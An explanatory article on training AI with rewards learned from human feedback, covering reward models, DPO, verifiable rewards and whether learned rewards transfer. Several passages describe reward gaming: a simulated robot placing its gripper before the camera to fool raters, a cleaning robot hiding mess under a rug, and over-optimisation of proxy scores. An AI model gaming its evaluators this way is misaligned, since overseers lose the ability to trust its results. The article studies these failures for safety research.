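# Training an AI on a reward learned from human feedback, and the risks of stacking optimisation stages

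## How a reward is learned from people and then used for training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare samples of an AI system's behaviour, a separate model learns to predict which sample they will prefer, and the system is then trained using that model's predictions as its reward. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the method up in 2017 on video games and simulated robots, and OpenAI later used it to train the language models behind ChatGPT. The method is attractive because a few thousand human judgements can guide a system through far more attempts than anyone could watch. However, the system trains only on an estimate of what people want. It is therefore uncertain whether the estimate is accurate on tasks nobody has judged, and what happens to its errors when a second optimisation process runs on top of it.

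Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains it with a thermostat. At each moment the thermostat reads the room's temperature and switches the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random. Over many attempts, the choices that led to reward become more frequent, until the heater comes on in a cold room and goes off in a warm one. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, though the word also refers to the system that follows the rule. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is usually a whole answer, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible answers.

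For many tasks, nobody can write the reward in one line as the thermostat's designer can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. A person who can perform a task can demonstrate it instead, but no one can show a many-jointed robot of non-human shape how to move. People can still recognise good behaviour when they see it, but scoring every attempt would be impractical because reinforcement learning often needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Two-stage training exists so that people don't have to score all of it. In one small task described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do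 a backflip with about 70 hours of simulated practice and less than an hour of a person's time.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A person looks at two samples of behaviour, such as two short clips of a robot or two answers to the same prompt, and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. Predicting comparisons also worked much better than predicting scores on their simulated robots, though neither had a consistent advantage on Atari games.

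The reward model is a neural network that takes in a sample of behaviour and puts out a single number. For language tasks, developers usually start from a copy of a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts words, with one that produces a score. The human data contain only choices, no numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

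P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) is the score of sample A. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72. Dividing 7.39 by their sum gives 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because the formula depends only on the gap. It reduces to σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A learned reward therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 5 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

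Training then adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For a comparison in which the person preferred sample w and rejected sample l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

averaged over the whole set of comparisons. In the example above, a person who picks A contributes a loss of 0.31, and a person who picks B contributes 1.31, which pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the human choice as the label.

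The formula assumes that raters almost never make errors when the gap in scores is large, but real raters slip at a fairly steady rate however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater responds at random. The basic formula also treats all raters as if they shared one hidden scale. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a common fix, which is to multiply the gap by a number for each rater's reliability. A reliability of 0.5 turns the 73% above into 62%. This handles carelessness better than it handles disagreement about what is good. If two groups of raters want different things, a single score has to be a compromise between them, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring such differences can leave the policy poorly matched to the people it is meant to serve.

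### Training the policy on the learned score

Once the reward model exists, the policy can train without people judging each answer. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which is whatever the designers want the behaviour scored by. The true reward is usually not available during training.

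With nothing to hold it back, the policy would move towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including answers unlike any that a rater ever saw, where the score is little better than a guess. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving. The charge is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's answers have moved from those of the starting policy. (It is the average, over the answers that the trained policy now gives, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their old one.) The objective is

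maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy in training and π₀ the starting policy, typically a language model that has already learned to imitate good human-written answers. The number β sets the price of moving. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw in its own training.

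This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting policy gives the better answer, which scores 2, a probability of 1%, and the worse answer, which scores 1, a probability of 99%. With β at 1, the better answer rises to 2.7%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 99.6%. Choosing β therefore means deciding how far to trust the score, and the exponential makes the result very sensitive to that choice. At β = 0.1, an answer that the reward model overrates by one point gets a weight about 22,000 times too large before rescaling. The formula also implies that an answer with zero probability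 at the start stays at zero, so the optimum only reweights answers the policy could already produce.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice, and developers instead approach the solution step by step. The standard algorithm in early systems was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. To include the penalty in the reward, the software takes each answer's score and subtracts β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one.

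### The founding experiment

Christiano and colleagues did not invent learning from human preferences, and they list a good number of predecessors. What they added was scale. They ran both stages at once, as three processes in parallel. The policy acted and learned from the current predicted reward. Meanwhile the software picked pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and sent them to a person. The reward model, which the paper calls a reward predictor, kept retraining on the comparisons collected so far. It was in fact a small ensemble, usually of three networks, and the software chose the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. (This last refinement was crude, and on some tasks it made the results worse.)

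The raters were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. The researchers gave them a sentence or two about the task and told them to pick the clip in which "better things happen". Raters could also declare a tie or say they could not tell. In the Atari games, the researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the reward model could not read it.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to train policies that performed nearly as well as those trained on the real reward. Results were more uneven on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In Qbert, the policy trained with human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's own score. Random exploration rarely overtakes a car in Enduro,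 so an untrained policy gets little to learn from the score, while the human raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Each human-feedback learning curve comes from a single run, so small differences between the curves mean little. The saving in human effort is clearer, since people judged less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task. For Atari, the researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, so cutting the labels further would not have saved much.

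Those tasks all had a real reward that the researchers had hidden. The method is meant for tasks that have none, and its best-known result on such a task is the backflip. A one-legged simulated robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat from about 900 comparisons, which took under an hour of human time. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which worked but produced a less elegant flip. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a policy learned to keep level with other cars in Enduro from about 1,300. The evidence for these behaviours is weaker than for the scored tasks, because the researchers supplied the feedback themselves and could judge the outcome only from videos.

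In one variation in the same paper, the team collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training and then stopped updating the reward model. As the policy changed, it met situations that the comparisons didn't cover, and the fixed reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. These runs used synthetic labels, which the software computed correctly from the game's real reward, so careless raters were not the cause. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to be interleaved with the policy's training, and retraining the reward model along the way has been one of the main remedies since.

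A simulated grasping robot failed for a different reason. It learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object, and the raters approved. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded this too, so improving the model could not have fixed the problem. OpenAI instead drew thick white lines in the scene to help the raters judge depth.

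### From summaries to chat assistants

Researchers soon used the design mainly for language models. Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summarising Reddit posts, a task where existing automatic measures of quality agreed poorly with human opinion. They collected 64,832 comparisons. Their model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and people preferred its summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

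The researchers on that project trained and monitored their raters closely. The raters agreed with them on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. So even careful judges of a fairly simple task differ on about a quarter of pairs, and no reward model can predict all of their choices. The raters also tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write up to the length limit. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that controlling for length cut the preference for the larger model's summaries from 70% to 65%. Length therefore explained part of the preference, but most of the gain was real.

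*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might type. Forty contractors wrote example answers, which OpenAI used to fine-tune its language model GPT-3. They then ranked the fine-tuned model's outputs to provide data for a reward model. The resulting models were called InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. By January 2022 the InstructGPT models were the default on OpenAI's service for developers, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with the same methods but slightly different data collection.

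In InstructGPT, a learned reward replaced human judgement during the policy's training. About 33,000 prompts went into training the reward model. The policy then trained on 31,000 unsupervised prompts, which had neither human labels nor a ground-truth reward, so it received only the reward model's score. This was a modest step, because the prompts came from the same stream of customer requests as most of those the contractors had judged. Success on such prompts shows that the reward model can interpolate, but the comparison with GPT-3 does not settle the harder question of whether it would work on a kind of task that no rater had judged.

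### Other ways to use the same judgements

PPO is only one way to use a reward model's scores to get better answers. Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy. The system draws n answers, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which draws a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the scores of the group. GRPO therefore does not need the extra network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward.

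DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by turning the exact solution above around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy's own probabilities:

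loss = −log σ( β · log[π(w | x)/π₀(w | x)] − β · log[π(l | x)/π₀(l | x)] )

In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better and was much simpler to run. It still assumes that a single hidden score explains people's choices. The DPO paper's subtitle fairly describes the language model as "secretly a reward model", because DPO removes a training stage but the policy still contains an estimate of human preference.

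All of these methods optimise an estimate, so they are exposed to Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) quotes as: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A score may track quality well across the answers a policy gives today but stop tracking it once the policy has been trained to raise the score. Over-optimisation is training past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Stiennon and colleagues had already encountered this with their summaries.

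### Learned rewards beside rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers don't need a learned reward. A program can check whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution, or whether code passes its tests, and return the result as the reward. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible, because the program gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and has fewer flaws for the policy to exploit than a learned reward.

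That advice describes much of current practice. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls verifiable rewards the dominant paradigm for training large reasoning models after their initial training on text, and GRPO the de facto algorithm. Lambert writes in the November 2026 version of his textbook that RLHF is "now just one piece of post-training", the name for everything that follows that initial training. In early 2023, RLHF was most of what people in the field talked about. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning as a whole has taken up a growing share of the computing that leading models need.

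Learned rewards are still used for qualities that a program cannot check. Lambert still presents preference training as a standard part of the recipe and names Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the models that have used RLHF. He says it shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, while verifiable rewards raise performance in domains where a program can check the result. Liu and colleagues likewise call the two complementary, because a checker captures only a narrow notion of quality and does not measure helpfulness, safety or tone.

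The two also overlap more than their names suggest. For open-ended tasks, some developers now write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for a good answer. A language model, called a judge, assesses the answer in words against each criterion, and software combines the verdicts into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this arrangement depends strongly on the quality of the judge. Language models sometimes replace the human judges in the first stage too. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model compares pairs of answers, and its choices can train the reward model. Such a system can learn from far more comparisons than contractors could supply, but its reward is then an estimate of what another model prefers, and any bias in that model passes into the policy's training.

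## Whether a learned reward carries over to tasks nobody supervises

InstructGPT's unsupervised prompts mostly resembled ones that contractors had judged. Designers would like learned rewards to work on less similar tasks too. "Unsupervised task" can refer to at least four situations, and relying on the reward model in each one requires a different assumption about it.

- More episodes of a judged task. The backflipping robot is an example. The reward model has to score attempts that resemble the ones people compared.
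- New prompts or environments. A robot that learned in a laboratory goes to work in a kitchen. Whatever predicted people's judgements in the laboratory must still predict them in the kitchen.
- Tasks harder than those people judged. A reward model that learned from solutions to easy mathematics problems scores attempts at difficult ones, which may contain errors of a kind it has never met. The hope is that the ability to check work extends further than the ability to produce it.
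- Tasks with no checkable answer. A judge that learned partly from mathematics and code scores an essay. Its standard has to carry over from one kind of quality to another, and nobody has a ground truth with which to find out whether it did.

Success in one of these situations is only weak evidence about the others.

### Reward on some episodes only

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 experiment, had described the general problem a year earlier in an essay called *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. During training, the policy receives a reward in labelled episodes but not in unlabelled ones, and its performance counts in both. An ordinary algorithm could discard the unlabelled episodes, but it would then learn very slowly. The challenge is to learn from them too. Labels may arrive at random, or the learner may request them, in which case it should also limit its requests.

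*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an influential research agenda, features the idea prominently under scalable oversight. This is the problem of training a system well when people can check only a little of what it does. One example is a cleaning robot that hides a mess under a rug. The user sees a clean floor and is pleased, but a full inspection would give a low reward. To do well at the semi-supervised problem, a learner has to work out when an easily observed sign, such as a pleased user, stops predicting the result of the inspection.

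When episodes are labelled at random, the labelled and unlabelled ones come from the same distribution, so the reward model only has to judge episodes like those it was trained on. The problem is harder when rewards are available in some environments but not in others. Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) studied this version in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. They give the example of a car that receives rewards on closed courses and must then drive on public roads.

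The experiments used four simulated tasks. A point-shaped robot steered around an obstacle that was 0.2 units high where reward was available and 0.5 where it was not. A cheetah-like robot jumped a wall whose height increased from 0.2 to 0.5 metres. A two-jointed arm, up to a hundred times heavier in the unlabelled environments, reached for a target. In another version of that task, the arm had to find its target in a camera image.

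They compared two ways of using the unlabelled environments. The simpler one fits a network to the rewards observed in the labelled environments and then uses its predictions as the reward elsewhere. The other, which they named S3G (semi-supervised skill generalization), first trains a policy where reward is available and records how it behaves. A second policy then practises in the unlabelled environments. Meanwhile the software keeps adjusting a reward model so that the recorded behaviour scores higher than whatever the second policy currently does. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, except that the demonstrations come from the machine's own earlier practice and not from a human expert. The success rates, measured over a wide range of settings, were:

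| Task | Policy trained only where reward was available | Reward fitted by regression | S3G | True reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Two-jointed arm | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jumping robot | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

In the camera version of the arm task, S3G raised success from 69% to 92%, and the true reward gave 100%.

The regression column is the closest to ordinary two-stage training with a fixed reward model. On two of these tasks, practising with that reward left the policy worse than no practice would have. S3G did better because it also updated the reward model on the policy's behaviour in the new environments, which required no new labels. On the obstacle task, S3G reached 79% while the true reward produced only 36%, so S3G's reward must have been easier to learn from than the true one. The 79% therefore doesn't measure how accurately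 S3G recovered the true reward. The goal stayed the same throughout, and only the physical conditions changed.

### From easy problems to hard ones

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a reward model could supervise problems harder than any it had learned from. The researchers used MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The training data included solutions for the easy problems (levels 1 to 3) but only the questions for the hard ones (levels 4 and 5). The researchers trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution for correctness, on the easy problems alone. They then used PPO to train a policy with 7 billion parameters on all five levels, with the process reward model as the only source of reward on the hard problems.

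The policy solved 34.0% of 500 test problems, five more than the best earlier model of its kind, which was trained with supervision at every difficulty level and solved 33.0%. This became the best-known result in favour of easy-to-hard generalisation. It is weaker than it looks because the margin is small and the figures combine easy and hard problems. Reinforcement learning raised the policy's score from 44.1% to 53.8% on the easy problems, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on the hard ones, or from 39 to 42 problems out of 262.

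Other runs in the same paper weaken the result further. A policy trained with DPO on only easy questions also scored 34.0% overall and 16.0% on hard problems. With the hard questions added to DPO training, the score on hard problems fell to 10.7%, below where it had started. So the reward model's scores on hard problems helped PPO a little and seem to have harmed DPO.

The case for evaluators trained on easy problems is stronger when they choose among finished answers. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on introductory programming problems and used it to pick the best of 16 attempts by a 34-billion-parameter model. On interview-level problems, the share of programs that passed every test rose from 3.3% for a single attempt to 10.7%. On competition problems, it rose from zero to three in 100. In mathematics, they chose answers by a majority vote over sampled solutions, weighted by the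 evaluator's scores. This beat an unweighted vote, especially on hard problems. They concluded that evaluators carry over from easy to hard problems better than the models that write the answers.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) supports the second half of that comparison. It reports that models trained on easier data do not improve consistently on harder data, or vice versa, and that results get worse as the gap in difficulty grows. Those models answered questions and did not score other models' answers, so the finding does not contradict Sun and colleagues. It does show why they wanted an evaluator, since hard problems would not need a learned reward if the answering skill carried over reliably by itself.

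### Learning from weaker labels

In the mathematics experiments, the easy problems had reliable human labels and the hard ones had none. On many difficult tasks, people can give labels but often get them wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), from OpenAI, introduced an experiment that imitates this. A small model stands in for the fallible human and labels the data, and a larger model learns from those labels. Researchers then measure how much of its ability the larger model keeps, usually as the performance gap recovered. If the small model scores 60%, the large one would score 80% with correct labels, and it scores 64% with the small model's labels, it has recovered 20% of the gap.

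Reward models have been a hard case. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on standard language tasks, but rarely more than 20% when predicting preferences.

Those tests drew the training and test data from the same source. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, changed the source. They trained on one collection of preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested on another, with different prompts, answer styles and labelling rules. The teachers had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students 8 billion. In one case the student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the original collection but by only 0.52 on a new one. In another, a student had recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on its home data and was slightly worse than its teacher on a second collection. (A percentage that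 large means that the gap was tiny to begin with, which is a good reason to look at plain differences in accuracy.)

Le and colleagues suspected that training on a single collection shifts the model away from general features it learned in pretraining (its initial training on large amounts of text) and towards peculiarities of that collection. They therefore added a penalty on the distance between the student's internal activations and those of a frozen copy of the original model. The penalised version was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but it failed in some pairings, and in one it scored 2.61 points below its teacher on the new data.

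Reward models trained without this handicap also have trouble with unfamiliar preferences. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 current models on pairs of answers that differed in style but not correctness, using a range of preferences about which style is better. The best model picked the preferred answer 69.97% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Learning from no labels at all

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without the teacher. They start from a pretrained language model and a set of unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". Their software then searches for the set of true-or-false labels D with the highest value of

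U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how confidently the model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labels that rank A above B and also B above A. The number α sets the balance between the two.

A small example from the paper has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. There are four ways to label them true or false without contradiction. A model with an ordinary notion of harmlessness can easily predict the verdict on honesty from the verdict on correct code, so the labelling that favours both has the highest U. With thousands of claims, there are too many labellings to try them all, so the software starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that raises U and, early in the search,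 some that lower it.

Models fine-tuned on these labels scored almost as well as models fine-tuned on correct labels. They scored 77.0% against 78.1% at judging solutions to mathematics problems, and 90.9% against 92.0% at spotting common misconceptions. On pairs of assistant answers, they scored 68.0%, while models trained on crowd workers' labels scored 65.5%.

The team, mostly at Anthropic, then tested the method in both stages. They used it to label 5,000 pairs of answers, fitted a reward model to the labels, and trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant on a reward model fitted to Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. This is the most direct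 evidence so far that a reward learned without human labels can train a capable assistant. However, the scores came from a reward model that Anthropic had built for Claude 4 Opus, so the experiment used one proxy to compare two others and would not have revealed a flaw that all three shared.

Wen and colleagues also built a task the method could not solve. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun, and labelled a poem as better whenever it contained the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than chance. The method can bring out a concept already prominent in the pretrained model, but it can't discover one person's unusual preference.

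Morality seems to be prominent enough. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applied the same method to 4,000 moral examples, used the resulting reward model to label many more, and trained a final reward model on all of them. Its accuracy was between 71.3% and 75.4%, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels.

Moonshot AI took another route to uncheckable tasks with its language model Kimi K2 (2025). The model acts as its own judge. It compares pairs of its answers to open-ended prompts against a rubric, and the results serve as reward. Moonshot keeps training this judge on tasks whose answers a program can check, in the expectation that better judgement there will improve its verdicts on writing and conversation. The company's technical report concedes that the criteria may favour answers that sound confident even where the question is ambiguous.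 Kimi K2 was a strong model, but that does not reveal how much the practice on checkable tasks improved the judge's opinion of an essay. (Later systems have also trained separate judges by reinforcement learning for such tasks.)

As developers reduce human supervision, the reward depends more on regularities inside the models. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey methods for training with less supervision in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, and warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

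### What the data cannot settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) studied how much any learner could know about the true reward, even with unlimited data. Often several reward functions fit the data equally well. This is harmless if they all lead to the same behaviour, but reward functions that do so in the environment where the data came from may lead to different behaviour in other environments.

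Suppose a delivery robot can send a parcel by lift or do nothing. The lift opens at the front or the back of the building, each half of the time. The true reward is 1 for a delivery at either door and 0 for doing nothing. Now consider a rival reward that gives 1 + k at the front and 1 − k at the back. Its average in this building is

½(1 + k) + ½(1 − k) = 1

whatever k is. Both rewards therefore put the same value on using the lift, and an expert who follows either one behaves identically. No number of demonstrations can tell them apart.

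In a second building the lift opens at the front only 40% of the time. The true reward still averages 1. The rival averages

0.4(1 + k) + 0.6(1 − k) = 1 − 0.2k

When k is 100, this is −19, so a robot trained on the rival reward leaves the parcel where it is. When k is −100, it is 21. Changing k can make the value any number, even though all these rewards fitted the first building perfectly.

Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. An environment's dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes. If the dynamics change, we can pick any expected reward for each action whose probabilities changed, and some reward function will fit the original data perfectly and give exactly those values in the new environment. This holds for any true reward and any change in dynamics. The theorem covers learning from expert demonstrations and from anything that can be computed from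 a Q-function, which gives the expected total reward of each action in each situation.

Human comparisons are more informative. If a rater watches one clip of a front-door delivery and one of a back-door delivery and has no preference, then k must be zero. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of short clips can fix the reward of every step that was possible in training. Their proof compares a one-step clip with an empty clip, whose reward is zero. If P is the probability that the rater prefers the one-step clip, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

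R = log[P / (1 − P)]

when the rater's choices follow the formula exactly. No real rater judges empty clips, and the result also requires unlimited comparisons. Even then, the data say nothing about steps that could not happen in training. If the lift in the second building can also open onto the roof, a delivery to the roof may have any learned reward whatever.

Language models have a similar gap. Suppose raters compare formal answers with one another and casual answers with one another, but never a formal answer with a casual one. Adding 10 to the score of every casual answer would change none of the predicted choices, because the difference within each pair would stay the same. But a policy trained on the altered scores would learn to always be casual. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) measures this kind of gap in real data as connectivity, the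 degree to which the training comparisons link the answers in the test. The paper trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public collections and tested them all on one collection. Connectivity helped explain which reward models did well, even after accounting for the size of their score differences.

The theorem about changed dynamics requires a reward that can depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action itself. Skalse and colleagues point out that the freedom in the lift example disappears if the reward depends only on the situation and the action. A reward model that scores a prompt and an answer has that restricted form, so the theorem is more directly relevant to robots, and to software agents whose actions have uncertain results, than to a chatbot that gives one answer.

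The restricted form is still not enough to guarantee transfer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two environments in which actions have almost no influence on what happens next. Experts behave in nearly the same way whatever they want, so a learned reward that is the exact opposite of the true one explains their behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do determine what happens, a policy trained on that reward heads for the wrong state. The paper also shows that a reward that fits demonstrations from one environment closely enough will transfer to small changes in the dynamics, and that one fitted as closely to demonstrations from at least two sufficiently different environments will transfer to any other dynamics. Adding varied training environments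 therefore helps transfer more than adding data from a single one.

### Learned rewards that relied on the wrong features

Unwanted rewards of this kind also occur in practice. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward from examples of expert behaviour and examined how they did it. One environment was a small grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and covering it. The learned reward closely matched the true one, but a map of the pixels that influenced it suggested that it ignored where the goal had been before the move. The researchers guessed that the network gave 1 whenever no goal was visible, since an agent standing on the goal hides it. They tested this with artificial images. The network gave a reward close to 1 when they deleted the goal, and close to 0 when they showed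 the agent reaching one of two goals.

They found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network's output depended mostly on the score display. Christiano and colleagues had prevented this in their own Atari experiments by blacking out the score.

These wrong rewards did less damage than one might expect. In a grid with two goals, the learned reward gave badly wrong values, yet a policy trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The learned reward was still higher for reaching a goal than for wandering about, and the policy depends only on that ordering. In Seaquest without the score display, the learned reward became very noisy, but a policy trained on it still scored 540 points, against 934 with the true reward. The damage would have been greater in a slightly different environment. Michaud and colleagues imagine a grid with an object that removes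 every goal when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object and never earn any true reward again.

The networks learned from correct rewards rather than error-prone human judgements, so noisy labels cannot explain the shortcuts. They were also small, were trained from scratch on a narrow set of images, and had no way to acquire the concept of a goal.

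### Whether pretraining answers the theorems

This suggests an objection to the negative theory. The theorems consider every reward function that fits the data, including absurd ones, but a large pretrained model does not pick among them at random. Its training text included a great deal about deliveries, so it would be very unlikely to learn that a parcel is worth 101 at the front door and −99 at the back. Skalse and colleagues allow for this, writing that when two environments are very different, the learned reward will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit equally well. Pretraining might supply a good bias.

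The best evidence for the objection comes from a task that Wen and colleagues chose because models are far better at it than people. The task is to tell which of two blog posts a man wrote and which a woman wrote. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. A model trained on its own unsupervised labels was right 79.7% of the time, almost as often as one trained on the correct labels (80.5%). The bloggers had reported their own gender, so this result does not depend on another model's judgment. The model had learned the intended concept without being given any labels, and applied it better than people could.

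The work on weak labels only partly supports the objection. The penalty that Le and colleagues introduced improved transfer by keeping a model close to its pretrained state, which suggests that pretraining supplies features that carry over. But they needed the penalty because ordinary training on one set of preferences appears to degrade those features. The 24 reward models in *RMGAP* also show that pretraining, at the scale of current reward models, does not ensure that a model will follow an unfamiliar preference.

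The theorems establish that the data alone cannot guarantee success, but the objection is right that they do not predict failure. Pretraining does not restore the guarantee. It makes the choice among rewards no longer arbitrary, because the model learns whichever concept is most natural to it, but the sun poems show that this may not be the concept the designers have in mind.

Christiano considered an early form of this hope in *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, an essay from his blog that also appears on Arbital. He imagined a system that learns from human labels to recognise which scenes contain people. He expected such systems to match the labels more closely as they improved. The hope is that they would instead learn which scenes really contain people, and so be right even where the labellers are wrong. He advised researchers not to count on this until they understood unsupervised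 learning better, though he agreed that progress in it was a reason for more optimism.

A modern language model probably has a concept of what a careful person would say and another of what is true. The two almost always agree on tasks that people can judge well, so the training data hardly favour one over the other. They differ on tasks that people cannot judge, where a learned reward is most needed. Researchers can find out which concept a reward model has learned by withholding answers that they already know, as Sun and colleagues did with hard mathematics problems, but they cannot run this test on tasks with no checkable answer.

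## Why learning a reward first can beat learning the behaviour directly

These problems of transfer arise because a reward model stands between the human judgements and the policy. Even so, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers almost always trained the most capable models in two stages, and that studies by universities and companies comparing the methods had favoured this route too. In principle, DPO should never do worse, because it fits the policy directly to the raters' comparisons. By the data processing inequality, no computation on data can add information about its source, so a reward model can lose some of what the raters expressed but can't add to it. The second stage doesn't recover what was lost, because its scores all come from that model.

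### Why the two routes should agree

Swamy and colleagues first prove that, under ideal conditions, both routes produce the same policy. Any policy can serve as a reward model if we score each answer by the logarithm of the probability the policy gives it. The theorem assumes that the available reward models are exactly those that policies can express this way, and that both routes find the exact optimum. Its simplest version replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness.

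Suppose direct training finds that the policy π̂ predicts the raters' choices best. A reward model chosen from the same set of functions, with the same data and loss, must then be

r(y) = log π̂(y)

The second stage looks for the policy proportional to exp(r(y)), which is π̂(y) again, so all its computation goes into recovering a policy that direct training had already found. This holds for any set of comparisons, however small or patchy. Another version restores the KL penalty, but it must also assume that the network can express the best of all possible policies.

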